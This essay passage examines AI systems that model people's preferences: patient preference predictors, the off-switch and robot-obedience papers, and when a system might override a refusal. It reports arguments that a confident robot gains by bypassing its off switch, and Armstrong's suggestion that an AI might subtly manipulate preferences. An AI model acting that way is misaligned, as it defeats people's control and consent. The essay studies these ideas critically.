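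Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would fine-tune, or further train, a language model on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Engineers could train the model more times on her medical records than on her shopping history to give the medical records more influence. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much she would want her family involved.

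In S's case, the population model might find that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while the personalised model might infer from her own writing that she would have wanted it. The personalised model's prediction therefore more plausibly depends on her attitudes, as any reconstruction must if it is to be hers.

### A prototype with 70.6% accuracy

Starke and colleagues published a working prototype in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It used machine learning on common personal data to predict people's preferences about hypothetical treatments, with a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. It resembles the personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues proposed, but uses somewhat different methods from the fine-tuned language model they had in mind. Two of the prototype's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised that proposal as too optimistic.

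Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, quote the developers' conclusion that the prototype performed "on par with or better than" typical published estimates for surrogates. Register and colleagues make the stronger claim that it predicts preferences more accurately than most human surrogates. The developers' wording is safer because the difference is small and the surrogate estimates come from other studies. If surrogates are right about two thirds of the time, the prototype is right for roughly four more patients in every hundred, which could be because the questions were easier or the people more predictable.

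A stricter test would compare the prototype's predictions with those of the patients' relatives, using the same patients and treatments. It would also measure how often giving every patient the most common answer is correct. In the Stanford survey, that method matched 59.3% of answers without any knowledge of the individual.

Earp and colleagues also cite the Stanford digital twins, and suggest that an interview focused on medical preferences might reach something like 85% accuracy, much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people gave the same answers when retested. It corresponds to matching about 68% of people's actual answers, which is close to the usual figure for surrogates. Even these two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey questions weren't about life support and many offered more than two answers, which made them harder to guess.

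How accurate a predictor has to be depends on its role. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a predictor should clearly outperform surrogates if it is used to question their decisions or settle family disputes. Earp and colleagues answered that a predictor no better than a surrogate could still work faster, relieve some of the family's distress, and help patients who have no surrogate. Those benefits are a good reason to use it as an extra source of information, but they don't justify making its prediction a strong default, especially when a mistake could end the life of someone who wanted treatment.

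### Reasons about the wrong people

Critics of the population model object that facts about other people are the wrong kind of reason for deciding about S. Suppose 80% of women like her would refuse tube feeding. That figure would be the same if she had passionately wanted it. Stephen John has defended a strong version of this objection, according to which people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have considered herself.

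The personalised predictor is meant to address this by using data about S. Starke and Jox replied that a fine-tuned model might still fall back on the views most common in its original training data. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues called this a technical problem, since engineers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and said that only experiments could show how often it happens. The Stanford results suggest it could happen often. Even the best-informed twins gave the model's default answer more than half the time, although some people do hold the default view.

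Rzepiński and colleagues argue that a decision about a patient should be certain to match her preferences, and that inference from patterns in data can't guarantee this. Earp and colleagues reply that no surrogate could meet such a standard, and that doctors routinely use treatments without knowing exactly why they work. This answers the demand for certainty but not John's objection, because a relative who guesses wrongly about S may still have tried to reason from what S cared about.

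### Whether a model has to grasp the patient's reasons

Starke and Jox also argued that respecting a patient means applying her personal reasoning, which requires the kind of understanding that comes from a shared life. Earp and colleagues doubt that this is necessary. If a grandfather wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing his preference helps his family even if nobody knows the reason for it. And if shared lives gave surrogates reliable access to patients' reasoning, surrogates would probably predict patients' wishes better than they do.

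They add that a language model could offer reasons for people to examine. For example, it might predict that a man called John would refuse life support, and cite a 1990 email in which he wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. The family could then consider whether John meant it and whether he still thought so.

The email is useful because the family can read it. A reason the model composes is less useful because it may sound right without having influenced the prediction. The readers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment similarly gave plausible explanations for judgements that had other causes. Knowing only the answer is also risky when circumstances change. If the grandfather feared being a burden, a new treatment that let him live independently might change his answer, and someone who knew his reason would see that.

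### Misleading data and missing answers

People often curate what they post online, so some critics worry that a predictor trained on a patient's posts would learn a public image shaped by fear of judgement and a wish to impress. Earp and colleagues agree that people present themselves this way, and suggest using interviews, questionnaires and medical records alongside the posts or in place of them. They also mention evidence that people who feel able to express their "true self" online post more often and more revealingly, which might help show whose posts to trust. That inference seems speculative, since people could post often and revealingly for many reasons.

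Their better reply is that advance care planning has the same weakness. Someone discussing her future care in front of her children may stress family and religion and play down her desire for independence. But a patient who signs a directive for her children's sake has still made a decision, whereas a remark she posted to impress her friends is only poor evidence of what she might decide.

Researchers also can't directly check a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because she can't confirm it and may have left no record of her wishes. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she thinks. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that it applies equally to surrogates. They propose testing predictors on people who can still answer hypothetical questions. Researchers could also compare predictions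 from earlier data with what patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after they recover.

These tests would compare predictors and relatives fairly. They wouldn't fully show how either performs in a real crisis, because a healthy person asked about a coma is stating a preference about something she has never experienced. Jonathan Herington and Benzi Kluger raised a related objection, that patients predict their own future preferences poorly. A predictor that perfectly matched a patient's answers would reproduce her mistakes about what illness is like.

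### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor, or P4, fails no matter what data the patient leaves behind. If her records show what she wanted, her family can read them, so the predictor is unnecessary. Using it may even be worse than reading the records, because fine-tuning strips away when she made a remark, who heard it and whether she was joking. If her records don't show what she wanted, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people. It then predicts as the population model does, but in language that sounds like the patient's, which could easily mislead a distressed family.

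Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them. In John's case, the retriever would show the email about the stroke without a prediction.

The dilemma is convincing when the records contain either an explicit statement or nothing relevant, but many patients probably leave something in between. S may have written about nursing her grandmother, about her faith and about her dislike of hospitals without mentioning tube feeding. Together, these remarks might still support an inference about her preference. Similarly, the Stanford interviews gave some basis for inferring far more survey answers than they contained.

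In cases like these, a retriever can find the clues, but people still have to combine them. Relatives may do this badly, and research on judgemental bootstrapping suggests that a formula could do it more consistently. But S's writing may not show how much her faith mattered to her compared with her dislike of hospitals. If it doesn't, a model will take that weighting from other people or from its designers' assumptions, and Marchegiani's worry will apply to the most important part of the answer. Showing the family both the prediction and the statements behind it might be a reasonable compromise, but this requires identifying which statements the model actually used, and Marchegiani doubts that current methods can do so for a fine-tuned model.

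### Enabling a choice instead of inferring it

Funer and Hempeler would rather use technology to help people decide in advance. They accept that predictors might help when a patient has left no guidance, but argue that a directive is better because it is both direct evidence of a preference the patient formed and an act. They quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Like making a promise, writing a directive does something that an accurate prediction of its contents does not.

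This is the authorship view applied to medicine, and it explains why a directive ranks above a prediction. It is less useful for choosing between a prediction and a relative's guess, because the patient is the author of neither. She can change that while she is well by appointing a relative to decide for her, or by authorising a predictor and saying which data it may use. If she trusts her sister's judgement more than any forecast, that is a preference about how others should decide for her, and it still holds even if a predictor is more accurate.

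Earp and colleagues agree that a recent advance directive covering the patient's exact situation would be ideal. But they point out that too few people have written one despite decades of encouragement, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record, and think planning should therefore be made more accessible and easier to revise.

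Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested a way to combine the two approaches. A predictor could fill in a draft directive while the patient is still well, and she could then correct and approve it. Her approval would make the predictions her own decisions, but its value would depend on how carefully she read the draft. She might approve a wrong prediction, just as most participants in the Swedish park accepted a reversed answer as their own. A designer could reduce this risk by asking her to answer the most important questions before showing her the predictions.

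### Correcting a patient who can decide

Some of the case for predictors rests on the claim that surrogates see patients' preferences through their own biases. Segers asks in *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) whether this reasoning could also lead to overruling competent patients. Segers doesn't recommend that, but thinks that the argument reopens the debate about paternalism. In outline, the argument for favouring a predictor over a surrogate is this:

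1. Doctors should give patients the treatment that fits their preferences.
2. Surrogates have a biased view of those preferences.
3. A predictor identifies them more accurately.
4. So when the two disagree, doctors should give more weight to the predictor.

The argument keeps the same form if "patients" replaces "surrogates". Patients can be frightened, tired or swayed by how a doctor describes the odds, so the second premise would often be true of them too. Whether the third premise holds depends on what the predictor is designed to predict.

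If a predictor is meant to identify the choice a patient would make, it can't be more accurate than a competent patient, because her actual choice is the correct answer. It can be more accurate than a surrogate, who has to guess what she would choose. The argument from accuracy therefore works against relying on surrogates, but not against letting competent patients decide.

Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at a patient's likely choice or at her values. Earp and colleagues replied that it should identify the treatment that fits her deeper preferences and values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. Their example is a patient with a morbid fear of needles who would have refused an intravenous drug. Once she is unconscious, they think, doctors shouldn't withhold the drug merely because of her phobia. This standard makes the predictor more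 humane for unconscious patients, but it also implies that the same patient would be misjudging her own preferences if she refused the drug while awake.

One could resist this step by denying that anyone can identify the deeper preferences. *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* argues that no method could let observers reliably recognise whether another person's desires are authentic. If so, nobody could show that the predictor was more accurate than the patient. But this objection would also undermine the use that Earp and colleagues support, because nobody could show that the predictor had found an unconscious patient's deeper preferences.

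The authorship view separates the two cases better. When a surrogate says that S would have refused tube feeding, he is giving evidence about her, and better evidence can outweigh his. A competent patient who refuses a drug may also be giving evidence about her values, and she may be mistaken about them. But she is also withholding consent, and a more accurate account of her values doesn't supply it. The argument from bias could still give her doctor a reason to ask about the needles or offer a tablet. This defence of her refusal assumes that she is competent, so doctors could easily defeat it by treating disagreement with the predictor as a sign that she isn't.

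An old directive that conflicts with a newer prediction is a harder case. Suppose S had signed a directive at 20 refusing tube feeding, and a predictor trained on her recent emails indicated that by 26 she would have wanted it. Earp and colleagues list being up to date as one of the predictor's advantages. The emails might be good evidence that S had changed her mind, but she never withdrew the directive. If signing it was an act of deciding, a change of mind may not have been enough to undo it, and her family would have to choose between what she last decided and what she probably last preferred.

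## When a system should act on its model against the person's word

S can no longer object to what her family decides, but most people whose preferences a system models can. A system that acts for them needs a rule for what to do when they object. Deference means following the person's instruction even when it conflicts with the system's model of their preferences. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have worked out mathematically when a system built only to serve someone should defer.

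### When obedience serves a person badly

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who supervises a robot. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. She knows her preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them, most often when the options are nearly equal. The robot has to infer her preferences from her orders.

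A robot that always obeys a person repeats all of that person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average at every step if it picks the action that is best on average across all the preferences the person's orders leave possible. It does strictly better overall unless the person never errs. If Ana has ordered decaf every evening for a year and tonight taps the button next to it, a robot that brings decaf probably serves her better than one that brings what she tapped. In the long run, the robot carries out an order only when the order is right, so the eventual gain is larger for people who make more mistakes, although the robot also learns more slowly from their orders.

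The proof assumes that the robot's model can represent everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Superfluous features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed.

An abstract example in the paper can be illustrated with a robot that describes coffee only by size and assumes that a customer likes either more coffee or less. On that model, a customer's favourite is always the large or the small. When Ana orders a medium, the robot can only interpret her order as a mistake, because no preference it can represent makes the medium her best choice. It therefore never brings her a medium, even though that is what she wants.

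Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether the robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have recommended the same action. Their preferred method of estimation looks for preferences that would make a single order correct, so with an adequate model the recommendation and the order should nearly always agree. If they often disagree, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

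### Why an uncertain system should wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best by her preferences, but it isn't sure whether this action is best.

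If the person always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision than by acting, because she will allow a good action and stop a bad one. The less certain the robot is that the action is good, the more it gains by waiting. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to bypass her if there is any chance that she would wrongly stop it.

People do make mistakes, and sometimes a robot should take this into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, they show that its incentive to wait is

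σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² is its uncertainty about that estimate. R measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's true value, and C is the probability that she would overrule the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, R would be 0 and her intervention would carry no information about the action's value.

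Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what someone wants is of little use to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Their model also assumes, as they acknowledge, that the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her response. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself. A system that reconstructs preferences has such sources, including emails, purchases and interviews. The more certain these make it, the less reason it has to defer, whether or not the certainty is justified.

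### One threshold for asking and overriding

A simple example combines the two results. Suppose a system can book Ana a week at her parents' house. The visit is worth +10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The system estimates a probability p, above one half, that she wants to go. If it asks her, her answer is wrong with probability e.

If the system books the visit without asking, the expected value is

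10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If it asks and does as she says, it gains 10 when she wants to go and says yes, and loses 10 when she doesn't want to go but says yes by mistake. The expected value is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

The system should therefore ask Ana when her chance of being wrong, e, is less than its own chance of being wrong if it books the visit, 1 − p.

The same threshold determines whether to override a refusal. After Ana says no, the probability that she wants to go anyway is pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)), which exceeds one half exactly when e > 1 − p. The thresholds match because asking is pointless if the system would book the visit whatever she answered.

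| Probability that she wants to go (p) | Chance that her answer is wrong (e) | Value of acting | Value of asking | Probability that she wants to go after saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 3 | 39% |
| 90% | 5% | 8 | 8.5 | 32% |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 7 | 69% |

The system should override her only in the last row, and even there only if the stakes are equal. If an unwanted visit harmed her by 30 instead of 10, the system should accept her refusal. Booking the visit against her word in the last row is worth about 3.8 to her on average, so the system should also accept her refusal if being overruled would in itself harm her by 4. A system that leaves out her preferences about who decides will override her too often.

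It is harder to find e, how often Ana is wrong. Retest agreement only shows how often she changes her answer. A digital twin's accuracy doesn't help much either, because researchers score a twin by whether it agrees with the person's own answers. A score of 73% measures how well the twin predicts Ana's answers and isn't evidence about when to disregard them. If the visit is a choice that Ana settles by committing herself, her answer doesn't report a preference she already has, so she can't be wrong about it. Then e is 0, and the system should always ask.

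### How confidence turns an objection into an error

Suppose the system puts the probability that Ana wants to go at 90% when it is really 60%, and her answers are wrong 20% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 8 for acting and 7 for asking, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 4 for asking.

Suppose the system asks anyway on 100 such occasions but overrides every refusal. Ana wants to go on 60 of them and says no by mistake on 12. She doesn't want to go on the other 40 and correctly says no on 32. The system overrides all 44 refusals, including the 32 that were right. It calculates that 69% of her refusals are errors, but the true figure is 27%. Her refusals could have corrected the system, but because it is too confident, it substitutes its judgement for hers and counts her objections as further evidence that she doesn't know what she wants.

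The system could notice that its figures are wrong, because they predict that Ana will refuse 26 times in 100 and she actually refuses 44 times. The sensible response is to lower its estimate of how often she wants to go. But it could also keep the 90% estimate and conclude that her answers are wrong 42.5% of the time, which predicts 44 refusals just as well. It would then trust her even less. As with Ben's desserts, the record fits both a person who means no and a person who keeps making mistakes. The test that Milli and colleagues propose avoids this mistake by treating orders that don't fit the model as a sign that the model is inadequate.

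### When the person rejects the whole result

Besides disagreeing about a single act, a person can reject a whole synthesis of her preferences because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects most people to do this, and his research agenda leaves open what should happen when an AI tells someone "this is what you really prefer" and she says no. Her refusal amounts to a preference for rejecting whatever any such process computes. Including that preference in the synthesis can't satisfy it, because she would reject the new synthesis too.

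Armstrong thinks almost everyone has this preference, though only weakly. He expects people's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly turning them into people who want the result. Because he regards the synthesis as constructed, he sees some room for compromise. The AI could produce a first version and refine it with the person, who might then be more willing to accept it. He adds that if the designers are confident the result is fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it.

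One reader of the agenda asked why anyone would want the manipulation. Armstrong replied that when a machine tells people their true preferences, they will insist that their preferences are subtly different. He said the manipulation would compensate for these rebellious impulses, which could otherwise make the result unstable. The counter-proposal in the comments was to let people change the synthesis whenever they liked. They might learn over time that being capricious with their AI served them badly. If they found out that the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less.

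The counter-proposal seems right for reasons beyond the risk that manipulation would be discovered. If the AI changes what Ana prefers until she accepts its account, her acceptance is no longer evidence that the account was accurate. Manipulation also conflicts with Armstrong's method, which restricts the system to short questions so that it can't steer the answers. And Ana can have good reason to reject a synthesis even if it is safe, as any ranking of her job offers would be.

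Refining the result with the person is more promising, but the system still has to interpret her objections. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers an AI adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become. A lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her meat might ask it what to do. It reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang gives three possible explanations. The adviser may have been wrong about her, she may have changed, or its models may be right and she is denying it, either because she doesn't know herself or to excuse a lapse.

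Lang suggests some clues for telling apart an error in the model, a lapse and a real change in values. A user who says she never held a value is pointing to an error, while one who says she no longer holds it is reporting a change. Feeling that she has betrayed her principles suggests a lapse, and feeling estranged from them suggests she has really given them up. If the change is sudden, large and poorly explained, the adviser should ask for more justification before it revises its models. The user has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves.

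These clues can mislead, as Lang recognises. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong, and feels guilty. An adviser that took his guilt as a sign of a lapse would side with the principle he was right to abandon. Requiring justification also favours people who explain themselves well. Lang accepts that someone may have no answer when asked why her values differ today, and says that an adviser without decisive evidence should leave its models as they are.

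None of Lang's explanations quite covers Armstrong's case. Someone may agree that the adviser has described her correctly and still refuse to let a machine's description determine what she does. More data about her values would not answer her objection, which isn't about accuracy.

### What is left of Mill's argument

The best-known argument against overruling people for their own good is about accuracy. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill wrote that each person is most interested in his own well-being and has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. In terms of the threshold, Mill claimed that a person is nearly always less likely to be wrong about her own affairs than anyone who might overrule her.

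The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, thinks AI weakens this argument. He proposes a "choice engine" that steers each person towards what she would choose with adequate information and no behavioural biases. It might rearrange a menu for someone who eats sensibly all day and overeats at ten in the evening. Sunstein considers the engine paternalistic but compatible with liberalism, because every option stays available. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay by Brendan McCord, sets out this proposal in order to attack it.

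More of Mill's argument holds than Sunstein's proposal suggests. Mill's worry about general presumptions applies to current digital twins, which often fall back on the model's default answers. Lang points out that a system also depends on the user to learn much of what is happening in her life. Mill also claimed that the person herself is the one who cares most about how her life goes. A system could know more about Ana than she does and still serve the company that runs it. Sunstein acknowledges the danger of self-interested designers and calls for regulation.

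McCord argues that Mill would still object to a system that knew more than the person and whose owners had no other interests, because Mill also valued choosing as exercise. According to Mill, people develop perception, judgement and moral preference only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them. McCord's example is a woman who buys the car that a choice engine recommends. She may get a better car than she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed the options or worked out what matters to her. Doing this once is trivial. After ten years of doing it for every important decision, she could still reject the engine's advice, but she might no longer be able to judge when she should.

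Suppose a system is 70% sure what Ana wants, and her own answers are wrong 20% of the time. It should ask her, because her answer is more likely to be right than its guess. If years of relying on the system raise her error rate to 40%, then by the same calculation, it should override her. Each decision looks correct on its own, but her dependence on the system created the case for overriding her.

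McCord's evidence that this will happen is indirect. He cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, who found that high-school students did 48% better on practice work when they had ChatGPT, but 17% worse on later exams without it. Schoolwork has correct answers that students are trying to learn, so the result may not carry over to knowing what one wants. The argument from exercise supports leaving people the choices through which they learn what they care about, but it doesn't require them to make every choice themselves. Someone who leaves her insurance to a machine has more time to think about her job, and probably gets better practice from that.

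McCord also objects that a choice engine that corrects for biases needs normative assumptions about which tendencies are biases, however much it knows about the person. This objection doesn't depend on people losing any abilities. If the engine determines whether a person's late-evening meal is a lapse or a pleasure she values, what she "really wants" partly reflects the engine's standard, even though she experiences the result as help.

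### Acting, advising and questioning

A system can use its model of a person to advise her, or to ask questions that help her make up her own mind, and leave the decision to her. This differs from acting on the model mainly when the system is wrong, because she can ignore bad advice but has to live with a bad action or undo it.

Advice can be useful even when the person rejects it. Lang quotes a 2018 scenario in which the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu imagine a moral assistant that follows principles its user has chosen. A user picks utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever produces the most good overall. The assistant's advice is so demanding that he decides he isn't a utilitarian and adopts a milder view. A system that acted on his stated principles might have given away his savings before he found this out.

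Lang wants an adviser with more authority than a flatterer but less than a substitute decision-maker, an arrangement Lang calls "co-reasoning". The adviser points out where the user's stated values, hopes and behaviour conflict, explains its doubts, and expects reasons in return. It can decline to update its model of her, but it can't veto what she does. That limit makes its refusal to update tolerable, because if it wrongly concludes that the vegetarian is making excuses, she has to put up with an argument but can still eat the meat.

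People may defer to an adviser anyway. Lang cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, and worries that users will accept false claims about their own values. The way a system presents options can also influence a choice without any argument, most clearly when it sets a default. If an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, some will stay in it because they never read the form, and the employer will have acted on their silence without contradicting anything they said.

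Sunstein defends such nudges partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some form, so influence is inevitable. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, considers this conclusion hasty. People make many choices about the same way however the options are worded, and some known framing effects weaken with experience. Koralus compares the claim to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old cities grew without a plan. An employer can also require staff to choose for themselves, although nobody has enough attention to do this for every decision.

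Because of that shortage of attention, Koralus doesn't recommend giving up AI assistance. Without help, people may be unable to cope with the number of choices they face, but if they let AI steer them, they may end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes an AI that works more like Socrates, asking questions that prompt people to think and leaving the inquiry open, so that their judgements remain their own.

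A system that asks questions needs less confidence in its model, because it can ask Ana what she would miss if she lived far from her parents without knowing whether she wants to live near them. But it isn't neutral. Lang doubts that any Socratic AI could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. Ana endorses moving home only if she hears the argument from debt first, so a system that chose the order of its questions could determine her conclusion. Questions also take time, which someone booking a restaurant may not want to spend discussing what makes a good life.

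A small study suggests how people feel about some of these roles. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers people's identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals from their ChatGPT conversations. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 of these inferences. The users had picked out half of them, and the tool had rated the rest as especially sensitive.

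The participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Sometimes the inference was wrong, as when the tool treated a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as a fact about that participant. In 15 cases the inference was accurate but the participant didn't want the system to bring it up. Another participant complained that the system treated something she had mentioned once as a lasting fact about her.

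Comfort fell sharply when participants considered what others might do with the inferences. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company using them to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that would act on the participant's behalf. Some wanted to approve each action before a tool took it. These averages don't show how much the prospect of a tool acting lowered comfort, because the tools also came from outside the AI company. About half the participants also found such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising. The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI. Each inference was a single claim about a person, and a complete ranking of her preferences might provoke a stronger reaction.

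The researchers judged the tool's accuracy by each participant's own assessment, so the study couldn't reveal a case in which the tool's account of someone was more accurate than her own. For such cases, the most useful finding may be that participants could see which messages had led to each inference, and used them to work out whether it was based on a misreading of the context or made up. With that evidence, a person who rejects a system's account of her can explain what is wrong with it, which gives the system more than a bare refusal to weigh against its model.

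Monteiro and colleagues warn that approving every action could become an intolerable burden. A person can reduce that burden by deciding in advance which actions need her approval, and a system that stays within those limits isn't acting against her word. Ana might let the system reorder her coffee without asking, but require it to ask before booking a visit to her parents or accepting a job.

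## How predictions change the preferences they describe

Ana's answers can correct a system's model of her only if they don't come from the model. Suppose a system tells her that she likes quiet weekends at home. She has never thought about it, but it sounds like her, so she turns down a party and stays in. The system records another quiet weekend and becomes more confident. Its description now fits her, either because it was right from the start or because she believed it.

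When a system shows people the products, adverts and news predicted to suit them, they become more likely to buy, think and act as predicted. The ethicist Muriel Leuenberger calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*.

### When agreement stops being evidence

To see how the loop weakens the evidence, suppose the system makes 100 statements about what Ana prefers, and 60 of them are true. If she answers questions on the same subjects without seeing the statements, her answers match her real preferences 90% of the time. They therefore agree with 54 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones. Of those 58 statements, 93% are true, so her agreement is good evidence that a statement is true.

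Now suppose she reads the statements first, adopts half of them without further thought, and answers the rest as before. She agrees with 57 of the true statements and 22 of the false ones. This raises the system's apparent accuracy from 58% to 79%, but only 72% of the statements she agrees with were true when the system made them. If she adopted every statement, the system would appear 100% accurate, and her agreement would not show which statements had been true.

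The argument for reconstruction was that the system could find preferences Ana already had and couldn't state. Her agreement with the 22 false statements doesn't support that claim, however well it predicts what she does next, because the system produced that agreement. A defender of the system could still say that the statements have since become true. A preference that Ana formed because someone suggested it is still a preference, and the system will predict her better by taking it into account.

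The simplest independent evidence is an answer the person gave before seeing the prediction. The Stanford digital twins meet this standard because the participants had answered the survey twice before anyone used Opus 5.5 to predict their answers. The ChatGPT users who rated 77% of a tool's inferences about them as accurate had already read those inferences, so their ratings are weaker evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people construct preferences and concludes that asking about a preference helps to form it, so even early answers are partly shaped by the question.

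Another method is to show some people altered predictions. If the system told Ana the opposite of each of its 100 statements, and she again adopted half of what she read, she would agree with 71 of the opposites. Only the gap between 79 and 71 reflects her own preferences. If she had read no statements, the gap would have been twice as large, between 58 and 42. This test deceives people and may leave them with preferences they would not otherwise have had. Designers could avoid the deception by keeping some predictions hidden and checking those against what people later say and do.

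### Experiments with false feedback

In experiments that Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published in 2013, people saw a prediction of how much they would like a television programme, then watched the programme and rated it. The researchers had made the predictions up, but people who saw a high one gave higher ratings than those who saw a low one. A recommender that learns from ratings influenced in this way is partly learning from its own earlier predictions.

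Choice blindness experiments go further by changing what people believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 40 people to choose between photographs of faces in 15 pairs, and used the card trick to swap the chosen face for the rejected one in three of them. Participants then chose again from all the pairs, without any tricks.

When the experimenter hadn't swapped the faces, participants repeated their first choice 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they repeated it 56.6% of the time, and when they hadn't noticed the swap, only 43.8%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more than half the time. The effect also appeared when they rated the faces one at a time at the end. Rejected faces averaged 5.2 out of 10 if the experimenter had passed them off as the participant's choice, and 4.6 otherwise.

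The random swaps also deal with an objection to older studies of whether choosing something makes people like it more. Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that people's ratings of a painting can rise as much before they choose it as after. The choice can't have caused the earlier rise, so it's more likely that these people had liked the painting all along and their first rating was too low. Likewise, if Ana's ratings move towards a system's recommendations, the system may have changed her taste or merely been right about it. Johansson and colleagues could tell the difference because the experimenter, not the participant's taste, determined which photographs were swapped.

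False feedback can also affect political attitudes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions in two experiments, the first with 140 participants. Participants' attitudes were still different a week later, and the shift was larger among those who had given reasons for the reversed answers. A chatbot that asks Ana why she values quiet weekends could have a similar effect, because she would be giving reasons for a preference it had attributed to her.

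Evidence is mixed on whether false feedback about people's political views changes how they intend to vote. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers before a Swedish general election so that the answers placed them in the opposite political camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so they probably retained some trace of their original opinion. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates,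 but claims only a momentary effect.

In the choice blindness studies, people thought they were looking at their own choices and answers. People might well be more sceptical of an AI's claim about what they prefer. But an assistant that someone consults every day can repeat its claim for years, whereas these experimenters had one or two sessions.

### Meeting a future self

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a personal AI adviser. The 192 participants were people in the United States aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options, such as two careers or whether to move away. They answered questions about their goals and values and provided a photograph and a voice recording. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote the memories of an imagined version of the participant, 30 years older, who had taken one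 of the options. Participants talked to this future self through an animated, aged portrait that used a clone of their own voice.

The control group of 37 people thought about their decision in their usual way. The other participants met one, two or three future selves.

| Future selves the participant met | People | Change after the conversation | Same change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
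| One who took the first option | 38 | 18.4% moved to the first option | 8.1% |
| One who took the second option | 39 | 15.4% moved to the second option | 5.3% |
| One for each option | 38 | 34.2% moved to the other option | 10.8% |
| One for each option and one for a new option | 40 | 20.0% chose the new option | 2.7% chose something new |

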